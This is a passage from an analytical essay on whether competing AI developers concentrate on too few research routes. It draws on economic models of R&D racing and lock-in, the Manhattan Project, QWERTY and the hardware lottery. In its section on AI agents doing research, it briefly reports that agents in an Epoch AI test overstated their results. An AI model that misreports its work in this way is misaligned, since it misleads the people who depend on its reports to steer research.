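Under these conditions, the two firms choose projects that are too similar. When a firm chooses a project less like its rival's, it becomes more likely that one of them will succeed if the other fails. Part of that benefit goes to the rival, so the firm doesn't differentiate its project enough. The result also holds when a project can only succeed or fail, even if the winner receives less than the full social value, as long as winning alone is worth at least twice as much as being one of two winners.

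Dasgupta and Maskin's claim that rivals choose "too similar" projects is much weaker than a claim that they choose identical ones. They set aside the case in which both firms choose exactly the same project, so their model describes rivals that bunch together but still take somewhat different approaches. It supports a weak version of the concentration claim but gives no reason to expect nearly all effort to end up in one place.

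If researchers choose projects that are too alike, several of them will often make the same discovery, even when a different approach would have done as well, so independent inventions such as the aluminium process that Hall and Héroult both found in 1886 don't show that only one approach would have worked. Dasgupta and Maskin add that historians rarely record the teams that failed. The known coincidences therefore understate how much effort went into the same ideas, and they give no information about methods that nobody tried.

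When the model assumes that the firms' results are independent, firms choose projects with better expected results than would be efficient, and pay too much for them, because losing is so costly. Since a better result can mean an earlier one, this gives some support to the efficiency claim, because rivals will pay extra for a route they expect to be faster. Firms also tend to take too much risk, as long as very good results are not too rare. But the firms in the model know the odds of every project before they start, so the result does not apply to a fast route that everyone has misjudged.

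In later models, firms choose between problems of different value and difficulty. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, start with two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In each of two rounds, a researcher working alone has a 37.5 percent chance of solving a problem, and two working on the same problem have a combined 50 percent chance. The researchers would produce slightly more on average by starting on different problems (2.55) than by both starting on the valuable one (2.50). But if one starts on the valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from starting on the lesser problem, so both start on the valuable one.

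The same thing happens with many researchers and many problems. Suppose every researcher has the same yearly chance λ of solving the problem they work on, and future rewards lose value at a yearly rate *r*. Competition then sends

*m*(*z*) = (*z* − *z*₀)/π

researchers to a problem worth *z*, where *z*₀ is the smallest prize that attracts anyone and π is the payoff each researcher expects. The best number is

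(*r*/λ)(√(*z*/*z*₁) − 1),

where *z*₁ is the smallest prize worth pursuing. The number of competitors therefore rises in a straight line with the prize, while the number that would do most good rises only with its square root. Hopenhayn and Squintani compare this to traffic, where drivers crowd onto a road that would be the fastest if so many others hadn't chosen it. In one rough calculation without movement between problems, the best allocation was worth up to about 20 percent more than the competitive one. They think the losses can be far larger once researchers move from solved problems to new ones.

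In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, when all problems are equally valuable but some are easier, too many researchers choose the easy ones. This case is closest to the AI question, where every route leads to roughly the same prize. The comparison is only an analogy, because they model separate problems rather than rival approaches to one problem. They also assume that everyone knows which problems are easy. AI developers would have to guess, and effort would go to the route that looks easiest.

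*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) finds that competition misdirects firms towards easy inventions that are worth less, and towards difficult ones that let them keep more of the value they create. The model assumes that researchers can switch projects at no cost and that two teams on one project don't get in each other's way. Under these assumptions, it is best for everyone to work on the most valuable line of research and then move to the next, so concentrating effort is a mistake only when firms choose the wrong line.

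Governments would find this hard to correct. To steer firms properly, a policy would have to account for inventions that somebody could have made but didn't, but patents and prizes reward only inventions that exist. These rewards may even leave society worse off than no policy at all, according to an earlier abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted. Forecasters have the same problem when checking the efficiency claim, because they need evidence about routes that nobody took.

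The later paper by Bryan, Lemus and Marshall adds that the distortion grows as a field becomes more popular. In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug for the same disease is worth 6, but whichever arrives second loses half its value. Having the vaccine first is best, since the total value is then 13 instead of 11, but the drug is easier to develop. Suppose a firm has a 10 percent chance of success per year if it works on the vaccine and 20 percent if it works on the drug, and future earnings lose 5 percent of their value each year. With these numbers, the paper's equations imply that two firms would both work on the vaccine. With three firms, one would do better by switching to the drug, because another firm will probably develop the vaccine first and the drug is a quicker way to earn something.

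They then estimated the effect with data on Covid-19 projects from January to June 2020, before large government subsidies could have much influence. In the best allocation, 74 percent more firms would have worked on vaccines. Most of this shortfall arose because a vaccine is worth much more to the public than to its maker. If firms had earned the full social value of their inventions, racing would still have left a gap of 10.2 percent.

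In AI, the equivalent of the drug would be a product that a company can sell next year, and the equivalent of the vaccine would be a slow starter such as route B in the earlier five-company example. More competitors make the slow starter less attractive. In the simple example with *n* firms, by contrast, crowding drives firms toward the neglected route. That route was less likely to succeed, but if it did, it would have produced returns at the same time as the popular one. Rivalry may therefore leave plenty of room for risky routes, but much less for slow starters.

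### Gambling from behind

The rivals in these models start level, so the models are poor guides to a race with a clear leader. Suppose the leader will finish in 6 years and a second firm on the same route is two years behind. The second firm will lose if it stays on that route. A different route has a 20 percent chance of taking 5 years and otherwise takes 15. It takes 13 years on average, five more than the firm would need on the leader's route, but it is the better choice if second place is worth nothing, because it gives the firm a 20 percent chance of winning.

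Dasgupta and Maskin's result about risk rests on similar reasoning. In their example, a firm's rival has a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. A rival that gets a 5 is sure to win if the firm chooses the same kind of project, but could lose if the firm chooses one with the same average and a range of 3 to 6.

A race can spread effort over several routes for a reason unrelated to finding the quickest one. A trailing firm may gamble on a route it knows is slower on average. The leader can protect itself by putting a small team on the same route, which it can probably afford more easily than its rival can.

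For a firm that is behind, gambling on a different route instead of imitating the leader makes sense only if second place is worth very little. If the second firm could still earn more than a fifth of the prize by finishing in year 8, but nothing by finishing in year 15, it would do better to stay on the leader's route.

### A race without a finish line

For most technologies, coming second is still quite valuable. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that nobody really won a race to electricity, cars or computers. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich, but Toyota and Tesla are now just as important as the companies Benz and Ford founded. Thomas Edison's success gave the United States no special advantage, and every developed country has electricity today. Alexander makes one exception, for a very sudden takeoff, but he doubts this will happen while computing power is the limiting resource.

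In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, written for the law and national security publication Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that military AI competition has no endpoint. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but they expect military AI to keep improving. In their view, a country could win for good only by using its lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival. They also think the economic prize is smaller than it looks, because many customers switch between models based on price and convenience, and companies change places at the top of the rankings every month.

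Another argument is that rivals learn from the leader. Google published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Companies also train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

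Dasgupta and Maskin quote a history of the transistor, according to which perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built one in 1947 "from the mere knowledge that such a thing as a transistor was possible". A rival's success reveals the most valuable piece of information, which is that the route works.

These facts change the two-firm example in different ways. The table shows how likely route B must be to succeed before a firm will leave route A, whose chance of success is still 0.6.

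| What the firms earn | Chance B needs |
|---|---|
| The prize is 1, and two successful firms get half each | 0.43 |
| Two successful firms get 0.8 each, because they serve different customers | 0.55 |
| As in the first row, but a firm that fails copies the winner and takes 0.3 of the prize, which leaves the winner 0.7 | 0.30 |
| As in the first row, but a firm that fails copies the winner and takes half of the prize | Any chance above zero |

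If there is room for two successful firms, each loses less by taking the same route as its rival, so both have more reason to choose the more promising one. If a firm can copy the winner after its own route fails, it has less to lose by trying something unusual. Both effects arise when the first firm to succeed doesn't take everything, but the first encourages firms to concentrate on one route, while the second encourages them to explore others. Knowing that AI is not a race is therefore not enough to predict which route developers will choose.

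However, easy copying could reduce research overall. In the last row, a firm that did no research and waited for the other to succeed on A would earn 0.30, as much as it would by joining the race on A. Copying also leads firms to converge later, since everyone switches to a route once somebody has shown that it works. Reasoning models spread this way, and firms agreed much more on the route a year after o1 than they had before it.

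Arbel and Tokson name technologies in which leaders stayed ahead for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depended on factories and on practical skills that are hard to write down. Much of the American lead in AI before o1 also depended on chips and capital. After o1, in their view, algorithms mattered more and Chinese companies could innovate instead of following. They think that pressure to use computing power efficiently helps those companies compete. If so, the fastest route may differ between developers with plenty of chips and developers that are short of them.

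The strongest reply is that AI may be an exception because a system that can improve itself could turn a short lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson expect limits on hardware and electricity to slow that process. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that even a large lead would be decisive. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still failed to impose its will, and the gap between it and China is much smaller. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would create a much wider gap than these. Nobody can test that in advance, but developers who believe it will act as though there is a finish line, because their beliefs determine how they divide their effort.

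### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb is Alexander's main example of a technology that a country either has or lacks. It is also the best-known case of parallel development. The United States feared that Germany would build the bomb first, so the project was under about as much competitive pressure as any in history.

An atomic bomb needed either plutonium, made in a nuclear reactor, or uranium with far more of the rare isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium has. By May 1942 American scientists had three promising ways to enrich uranium. They could spin it in centrifuges, push it as a gas through porous barriers, or separate the isotopes with powerful magnets. They also had two designs for a plutonium reactor, one based on graphite and the other on heavy water. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the bomb programme's leaders, thought all five looked about equally promising.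 He warned that dropping any of them then might mean unknowingly backing the slower horse. The leaders decided to go ahead with all five.

The Manhattan Project's leaders gave up on the centrifuge in November 1942, after mechanical problems and slow progress. In December, a graphite reactor in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, and graphite became the main route to plutonium, with heavy water as a backup. In June 1944, when both large enrichment plants were having problems, General Leslie Groves added thermal diffusion, which the Army had previously passed over. This method separates isotopes in liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot surface and a cold one.

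| Route | Approximate cost to the end of 1945 | What it delivered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas through barriers | $510 million | Partly enriched uranium from early 1945 | Became the main American method |
| Magnetic separation | $480 million | The final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb | The Army shut nearly all of it by the end of 1946 |
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants | The Army closed it in September 1945 |
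| Graphite reactors at Hanford | $390 million | Plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb | Continued to make plutonium |
| Heavy-water plants | $27 million | A backup for the graphite reactors | The Army did not need them for the wartime bombs |

The whole project cost about $1.9 billion over the same period, so more than half of the money went to three ways of enriching uranium. The magnetic plant proved useful, even though the Army closed most of it within about a year of the war's end, because the barrier plant was late and could not have supplied a bomb by itself in August 1945. By then the plants were working in sequence, with thermal diffusion and the barriers doing the early stages of enrichment and the magnets doing the last. Nobody had planned in 1942 to combine the methods this way, but they began as alternatives and turned out to be more useful together.

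The bomb designers also needed a hedge. In July 1944 they gave up on a gun-type plutonium bomb because plutonium from a reactor would have started its chain reaction too early. They reorganised the Los Alamos laboratory around a much harder design that squeezed the plutonium with explosives. If that had failed, they would still have had enriched uranium for the simpler gun-type design. The plutonium bomb came first, in the test of 16 July 1945, and the uranium bomb followed three weeks later. That gap between the two main routes was tiny compared with the uncertainty when work began more than three years earlier.

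This is good evidence that intense competition doesn't always concentrate effort on one route. The fear of losing made delay seem so dangerous that the expense of pursuing several routes seemed small. The programme went beyond Nelson's advice by building full-sized plants without first using cheap prototypes to find out which route was best.

This case is weaker evidence about how competing AI companies will behave than about a national AI project or a very large company with several research teams. One government owned every route, so it benefited whichever worked first, just as a single owner would in the two-firm example. It could also spend almost without limit. A private company doesn't receive the benefit when its research makes a rival's failure less harmful, which is one reason Bryan and colleagues suggest allowing competitors to form joint research ventures.

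### Whether AI agents make new routes cheaper to try

Parallel development becomes more attractive as the cost of each attempt falls. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) shows this for research in which a few results are worth far more than the rest. A simpler calculation gives the same pattern. If success is worth 100 and each of many independent routes has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, the first route adds 30 to the expected value. The second adds 21 because it matters only if the first fails, and the next four add 14.7, 10.3, 7.2 and 5.0. The developer should therefore try two routes if each costs 20, four if each costs 10, and six if each costs 5.

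AI agents that write code and run experiments could bring the cost down in this way. They already do a lot of work at the leading companies. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, and more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once.

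The overall pace of research also seems to have increased. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated in a 2026 investigation at Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

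Agents can speed up research a lot without being any good at finding new routes. Epoch AI tested something close to that ability in October 2026. It asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, self-distillation policy optimisation, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

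The best attempts by recent leading models achieved only 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and the agents overstated their results. The savings from parallel development depend on accurate early reports. A company that ran twenty routes with agents and received twenty optimistic reports could not reliably decide which routes to drop.

The test required each agent to match a published method, which is harder than matching a typical human project because a published method is usually what worked after many unpublished attempts. The test also covered only one method. Inventing a training technique is a much smaller step than finding a new route to transformative AI, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether the agents could find such a route.

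A broader benchmark gives a similar impression. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports how well 13 leading models did on 45 research tasks that about 60 AI researchers had written for Scale AI. Each score is the percentage of the gap the model closed between a working baseline and the best possible result. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 29.7 percent. On tasks about pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, no model averaged more than 6.2 percent. These scores may understate the models' ability, because the best possible result can be a perfect score, such as zero error, that no human researcher would reach either. Still, the models improved least on the baseline in pre-training, where many of the most different routes would begin.

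The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, which suggests the same division of labour. If that is right, agents speed up small variations on the current route much more than they speed up starting a new one, and this could change which route is fastest. In the example of five companies, route A took ten years and the neglected route B would have taken six. If agents triple the speed of work on A and do nothing for B, A takes three years and four months. The companies would then have ended up on the fastest route, even though it was the slower one when they chose it.

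This effect is limited because agents that search the current route three times as fast will also use up its easy improvements sooner, which would give companies more reason to look elsewhere. But testing a new route would still require chips that companies could otherwise use for a product that already makes money.

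## How an early lead can entrench a slower route

A route that already has chips, software, customers and experienced researchers is easier to improve than one without them. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it or invest in it. Increasing returns support the concentration claim because they draw effort towards whichever route is ahead. But they weaken the efficiency claim, because that route may have got ahead by accident. Lock-in is when past investment keeps a technology dominant even though an alternative would have been better.

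Some of the returns come from experience, since engineers learn what goes wrong once a machine is in use. Others come from compatibility. As the economic history overview *Path Dependence* explains, a railway benefits more from a track gauge when more connecting railways use it.

### Arthur's model

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how small accidents can decide a contest between competing technologies. He had worked out the model in an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

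Technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose immediately and keep that choice. There are equal numbers of two types. R adopters naturally prefer A and S adopters naturally prefer B, but both types also gain from earlier adoptions:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | *a*ᵣ + *rn*ₐ | *b*ᵣ + *rn*ᵦ |
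| S adopter | *a*ₛ + *sn*ₐ | *b*ₛ + *sn*ᵦ |

Here *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of adopters who have already chosen A and B, and *r* and *s* are the amounts that each earlier adoption of a technology adds to its payoff for R and S adopters. While the two technologies are close, everyone follows their natural preference, so A's lead goes up or down by one depending on which type arrives next. R adopters start choosing B once B's lead is greater than (*a*ᵣ − *b*ᵣ)/*r*, and S adopters start choosing A once A's lead is greater than (*b*ₛ − *a*ₛ)/*s*. Beyond either point both types choose the leader, which widens its lead and leaves later adopters no reason to choose the other technology.

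Suppose that R adopters initially value A at 10 and B at 6, that S adopters have the opposite values, and that each adoption of a technology adds 1 to its value for later adopters. A lead of five settles the contest. If each new adopter is equally likely to be R or S, this takes 25 adopters on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning. If S adopters prefer B by only 2 instead of 4, A needs a lead of only three while B still needs five, and A's chance of winning rises to five in eight. The more strongly preferred technology is therefore more likely to win, but it can still lose. An observer who knows every payoff but not the order of arrival can calculate the odds but can't be sure which technology will win.

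An early lead doesn't entrench a technology that becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites, so later adopters turn to less-used alternatives, and early chance events stop mattering. Two technologies can also share a market if each does something the other can't. Until the 1920s, cotton manufacturers used both ring and mule spinning machines because rings were more efficient but mules could handle a wider range of cotton. Language models and robot-control systems might coexist for the same reason.

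### A better technology that never gets started

A technology can become locked in even when chance plays no part. Suppose all adopters are alike, and that after *n* adoptions the payoff from A is 10 + *n* and the payoff from B is 4 + 3*n*.

| Earlier adoptions of that technology | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 | 34 |
| 20 | 30 | 64 |

B has the higher payoff once each has had more than three adoptions. But the first adopter chooses A because it offers 10 and B offers only 4. The second adopter sees 11 against 4, and the gap widens with each further adoption of A. If twenty adopters look only at today's payoff, they all choose A and earn a total of 390, compared with the 650 they would have earned on B.

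At the start, a sponsor could fix this by paying the first adopter 6, the second 3, and the third, who would otherwise be indifferent, a token amount. After ten adoptions of A, the sponsor would have to pay a total of 51 across six adopters, and after twenty, 126 across nine. The total subsidy needed grows faster than A's lead, which is why Arthur thought that small taxes or subsidies would have no effect once a technology was locked in.

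Unlike the adopters in this example, AI developers look ahead. Foresight helps if one company expects to own B and collect the later gains, because it can then treat the early losses as an investment. But Arthur found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A developer that expects everyone else to back A also expects the best chips, software and staff to go to A, so it has good reason to back A too.

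### The keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of lock-in. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its moving parts from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873, but the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers had machines that couldn't jam in the same way, and some used a layout whose middle row could spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main rivals began to offer QWERTY as well.

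David's explanation starts with touch typing, which typists first learned on Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had, and each new user made QWERTY a safer choice for the next. Manufacturers adopted it because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists found it hard to relearn. David thought the industry had settled on the wrong standard. His evidence was a US Navy experiment from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard reportedly paid for itself within ten days.

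Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and again in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. According to a Navy report, 14 typists who switched to Dvorak got 75 percent faster, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY got only 28 percent faster. But the Navy had calculated the two groups' starting speeds differently, which cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's top expert on studies of this kind, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

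In the 1950s, a US government agency commissioned a more careful test by Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on a Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten typists of similar skill who got extra practice on QWERTY.

Strong's test shows that retraining wasn't worth the cost, but a defender of lock-in would expect that too. The stronger evidence against David is that ergonomic studies found differences of only a few percentage points, and that typists set speed records on rival keyboards in the 1880s, when buyers could still have chosen differently. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also concludes that QWERTY and its French and German relatives were efficient solutions to local needs. Typists may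 well be locked in to QWERTY, but they seem to lose little by it, so the case doesn't show that an early lead can protect a much worse technology.

### Reactors and cars

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. In 1990, the economist Robin Cowan studied their rise. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) summarizes his account, in which early military demand locked the industry into a design less suitable for civilian use. The US Navy needed compact reactors for submarines, and civilian manufacturers built on that experience.

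In this case, the early lead came mostly from one large early customer whose needs differed from those of later customers, rather than from random order of arrival. This pattern may be more relevant to AI, where the first profitable product could give a lead to a method poorly suited to the final goal.

The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) describes how two manufacturers sold 14 complete plants at low prices and lost heavily on them. The low prices led many electricity companies to underestimate the cost of a plant, and they ordered more without the same price guarantee. They had ordered most of the existing plants before anyone knew the actual cost of building and operating the first commercial ones. Market competition therefore did little to separate good designs from bad ones.

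That finding shows that buyers committed before they could compare designs, but not that another kind of reactor would have been better. Canada and Britain developed other types, so governments that were willing to pay could still pursue alternatives.

Arthur gave the petrol car as another possible case. One or two petrol models were temporarily better than steam cars between 1896 and 1898, and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a modern steam engine could weigh about the same as a petrol engine and cost no more to fuel. If that is right, the steam car may have lost because engineers stopped improving it. But a design study is weak evidence, since nobody had to build the engine in large numbers or sell it.

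In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that claims of path dependence in technology are probably overstated. He thinks that even if people had invested heavily in another path early on, they would often have ended up on the path they actually took, because its costs and benefits were better. Rob Wiblin suggested a middle position on electric cars, which already existed in the 1920s. They may not have been practical then, but early investment might have brought them forward by five or ten years.

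Dafoe offers this as a general judgement, and the keyboard evidence supports it. An error of five or ten years matters little in a history of the car but a great deal in a forecast of transformative AI. Even if Dafoe is right that technology usually ends up in the same place, an early lead could still determine which route gets there first.

### The hardware lottery

AI researchers depend on chips that they usually don't design. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

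Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's connections, in 1963 and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the kind of network that later transformed image recognition. The field did not widely accept deep neural networks as promising until about three decades after most of these components had been developed.

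Hooker attributes much of the delay to the computers of the time, which processed one instruction at a time and fetched data through a single narrow channel. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications, preferably all at once. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, could do this because engineers had designed them for video games and animation. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

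Symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules, had tools that suited it. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages suited to logic but awkward for neural networks. Several of the specialised AI computers of the 1980s also worked best with those languages.

Dafoe attributed the delay to the price of computing. Hooker argues that the kind of computer mattered too. By the early 1980s, some researchers were arguing that neural networks needed machines that could run many operations in parallel, but specialised hardware had too few customers to survive. If Hooker is right, some of the delay was avoidable. There is no way to test how much, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to model.

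The episode is evidence both for lock-in and for its limits. Symbolic AI stayed dominant for decades, then lost its position to a rival approach that ran on hardware whose development gamers had funded. Joshua Tenenbaum, who researches a different approach to AI, hopes for a similar reversal, and Klinger and colleagues quote him as saying it "might take another couple decades."

Today's hardware suits deep learning. Hooker estimated that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and makes economic sense only if its intended use lasts more than three years. Chip designers therefore optimise for methods that already have customers. Other methods can suffer as a result. Capsule networks, for example, were designed to help image-recognition systems cope better with rotated objects and with the way parts form a whole. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors,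 but their performance falls sharply on GPUs and other AI chips.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, in which a model writes a passage by repeatedly refining all of it instead of adding one word at a time. Engineers who optimise chips for transformers may neglect text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run.

Researchers have some influence over this, though. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which would also help create a market for it. The penalty also depends on how different a rival route is from the leading one. The world models that Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun want to build are still deep neural networks, so they can use much of the equipment that companies bought for language models. A route based on hand-written rules or on imitating the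 physics of the brain would benefit much less from that equipment. The hardware lottery therefore better explains why developers stay within deep learning than why they choose language models in particular.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

If an early lead is entrenching one route, researchers should be studying a narrower range of topics than before. Klinger and colleagues looked for this narrowing in papers on arXiv, an online archive that AI researchers use widely. They used a topic model, which infers subjects from words that tend to appear together, and measured the diversity of those topics in several ways. They also compared papers involving private companies with the rest.

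Diversity can fall because researchers crowd into fewer topics or because the topics themselves become more alike. One standard index, the Rao–Stirling index, combines the two:

*D* = Σ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ, added up over every pair of topics.

In this formula, *p*ᵢ is the share of papers on topic *i*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two topics on a scale from 0 to 1. If half the papers are on deep learning and half on a completely different method (a distance of 1), the index is 0.25. A 90 to 10 split lowers it to 0.09. An even split between two similar kinds of language model, with a distance of 0.2, gives an index of only 0.05, although neither kind dominates. Measured diversity therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the routes and how different the researcher judges them to be.

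Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, even as the field grew. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse than academic research and more influential, as measured by citations and collaborations. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, on the social and ethical effects of AI, and on uses such as health care.

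The concentration claim predicts this pattern, since companies face more commercial pressure than universities and study a narrower range of methods. But companies also own more data and computers, so they might favour such methods even without rivals. Stagnation is also milder than the narrowing in the paper's title. The paper's final version dates from January 2022, before ChatGPT, so its figures miss the years in which language models came to dominate investment. Counts of published papers have also become a poorer guide to research since then, because leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

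Even a sharp fall in diversity wouldn't prove lock-in, because a field that had correctly identified the fastest route would also narrow as researchers rightly abandoned worse ideas.

### Chollet's charge against OpenAI

François Chollet claimed, in a remark Afifi-Sabet repeated, that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years. This is a claim of lock-in, and it is true only if another route would have been substantially faster and money and researchers would have gone to that route if language models hadn't attracted them.

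A diversion can't delay AGI by more than the time between the diversion's start and AGI's arrival. Suppose the diversion began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030, the setback is at most about eight years, and it is that long only if the other route would have succeeded immediately. If that route would have needed five years, the setback is about three. A ten-year setback is possible only if AGI arrives after late 2032.

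The record of language models in 2026 therefore counts against the upper end of Chollet's range. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic would be surprising if language models were a dead end. Chollet could still be right, because AI agents have had weak results at inventing training methods, and his view will look much more credible if language models stall for a decade.

The other reason for doubt is that a boom in language models can shrink other routes' share of funding while increasing their budget. As a hypothetical example, the field might have received $1 billion a year without the boom, with 30 percent going to other routes. If the boom raised total spending to $20 billion a year but only 3 percent went to other routes, their share would fall by a factor of ten while their budget doubled from $300 million to $600 million. Chollet's complaint about the industry's focus could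 therefore be fair even if the neglected routes had more money than they would have had without the boom.

The gain would be smaller than it looks if the boom also raised chip prices and researchers' salaries. If everything became twice as expensive, $600 million would buy no more research than $300 million did before. Talented people are probably the scarcest resource, since an investor can fund another company more easily than find another researcher with an original and workable idea.

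A setback of ten years looks unlikely on this evidence, but one of a few years remains possible.

### Telling lock-in from a better route

Arthur warned historians against assuming that a winning technology must have been superior. That inference fails under increasing returns, because adoption improves the technology. In the earlier example, A yields 40 after thirty adoptions, while an untried B yields 4. A comparison at that point would make A look ten times better.

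It is fairer to compare the technologies after equal investment. After two adoptions each, A yields 12 and B yields 10, but A has improved by 2 since the start and B by 6. For AI, the useful evidence is how much a neglected route improves with each extra dollar or month of work, and whether that improvement continues as the effort grows.

Forecasters can also watch what developers do when switching becomes easier. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that computer users can change their keyboard layout in software, yet few have moved to Dvorak. These users don't need new equipment, though they would still have to relearn how to type. In AI, coding agents may soon make it easy to rewrite a company's training software for a different architecture. If developers then spread out over several architectures, past investment was probably holding them in place. If they stay with the transformer, it probably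 has real advantages. A start-up's choice is less informative than it seems, because even a company with no old software to replace must rent the same chips and hire from the same pool of researchers as everyone else.

The most direct test of lock-in would be a large, temporary push for a neglected route, perhaps by a government. If the dominant route is locked in, a big enough push could start a lasting shift, because the neglected route would attract its own users and tools. If the dominant route is better, developers would return to it when the funding ended. A small push that failed wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, because the cost of rescuing B rises and the push may have been too small to overcome lock-in.

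### How large an advantage a rival needs

Money that a company has already spent is gone whichever route it takes next, so it shouldn't affect the decision. What matters is how much the company would have to buy, build or learn again. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the condition: switching pays if the gain from the new technology, with future gains discounted to their present value, is greater than the cost of switching. If the gain is *g* a year for *T* years and the discount rate is *r*, a company should switch when

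*g*(1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r* > *C*,

where *C* is the cost of switching.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year on its current route, switching would cost $20 billion, and the discount rate is 10 percent. If the benefits last indefinitely, the new route needs to earn only 20 percent more to justify switching. If they last six years, it needs to earn 44 percent more, and if they last three years, 77 percent more. A company that expects the race to end soon therefore has less reason to switch, so competitive pressure can entrench a slower route even when everyone knows about the better one.

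The same is true when companies care only about finishing first. In the example of five companies, route A takes ten years and route B would take six. A company that learns this after four years on A needs six more years on either route, so it gains nothing by switching. After five years, A is the fastest route from where the company stands, so the efficiency claim has become true in a limited sense, although B would have been four years faster from the beginning.

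If B could reuse two years' worth of the work on A, such as data, software and general-purpose chips, it would need only four more years, and switching would save time until year six. If a rival route needs its own chips, the two to three years of development could use up most of the time it would save. Money is a smaller obstacle, because a company that can train a leading model can easily afford Hooker's $30 million to $80 million for a new design.

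A company that switches routes alone also loses some of the benefit of other people's work, including shared software, published research and staff who already know the method, so it may need a much larger advantage than it would if its competitors switched too. The companies best able to leave the dominant route are those large enough to design their own chips and write their own software, but many of them already make money from that route.

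## What AI developers have pursued, and how far they have converged

In 2016, the leading AI laboratories were trying several routes at once. DeepMind was best known for systems that learned to play games, and in March its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. In June, OpenAI announced three projects: a robot that could do basic housework, an agent that could carry out complex tasks described in ordinary language, and a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games (OpenAI, 2016). Its founders also set aside a large share of their effort for basic research because they thought their existing ideas would not be enough.

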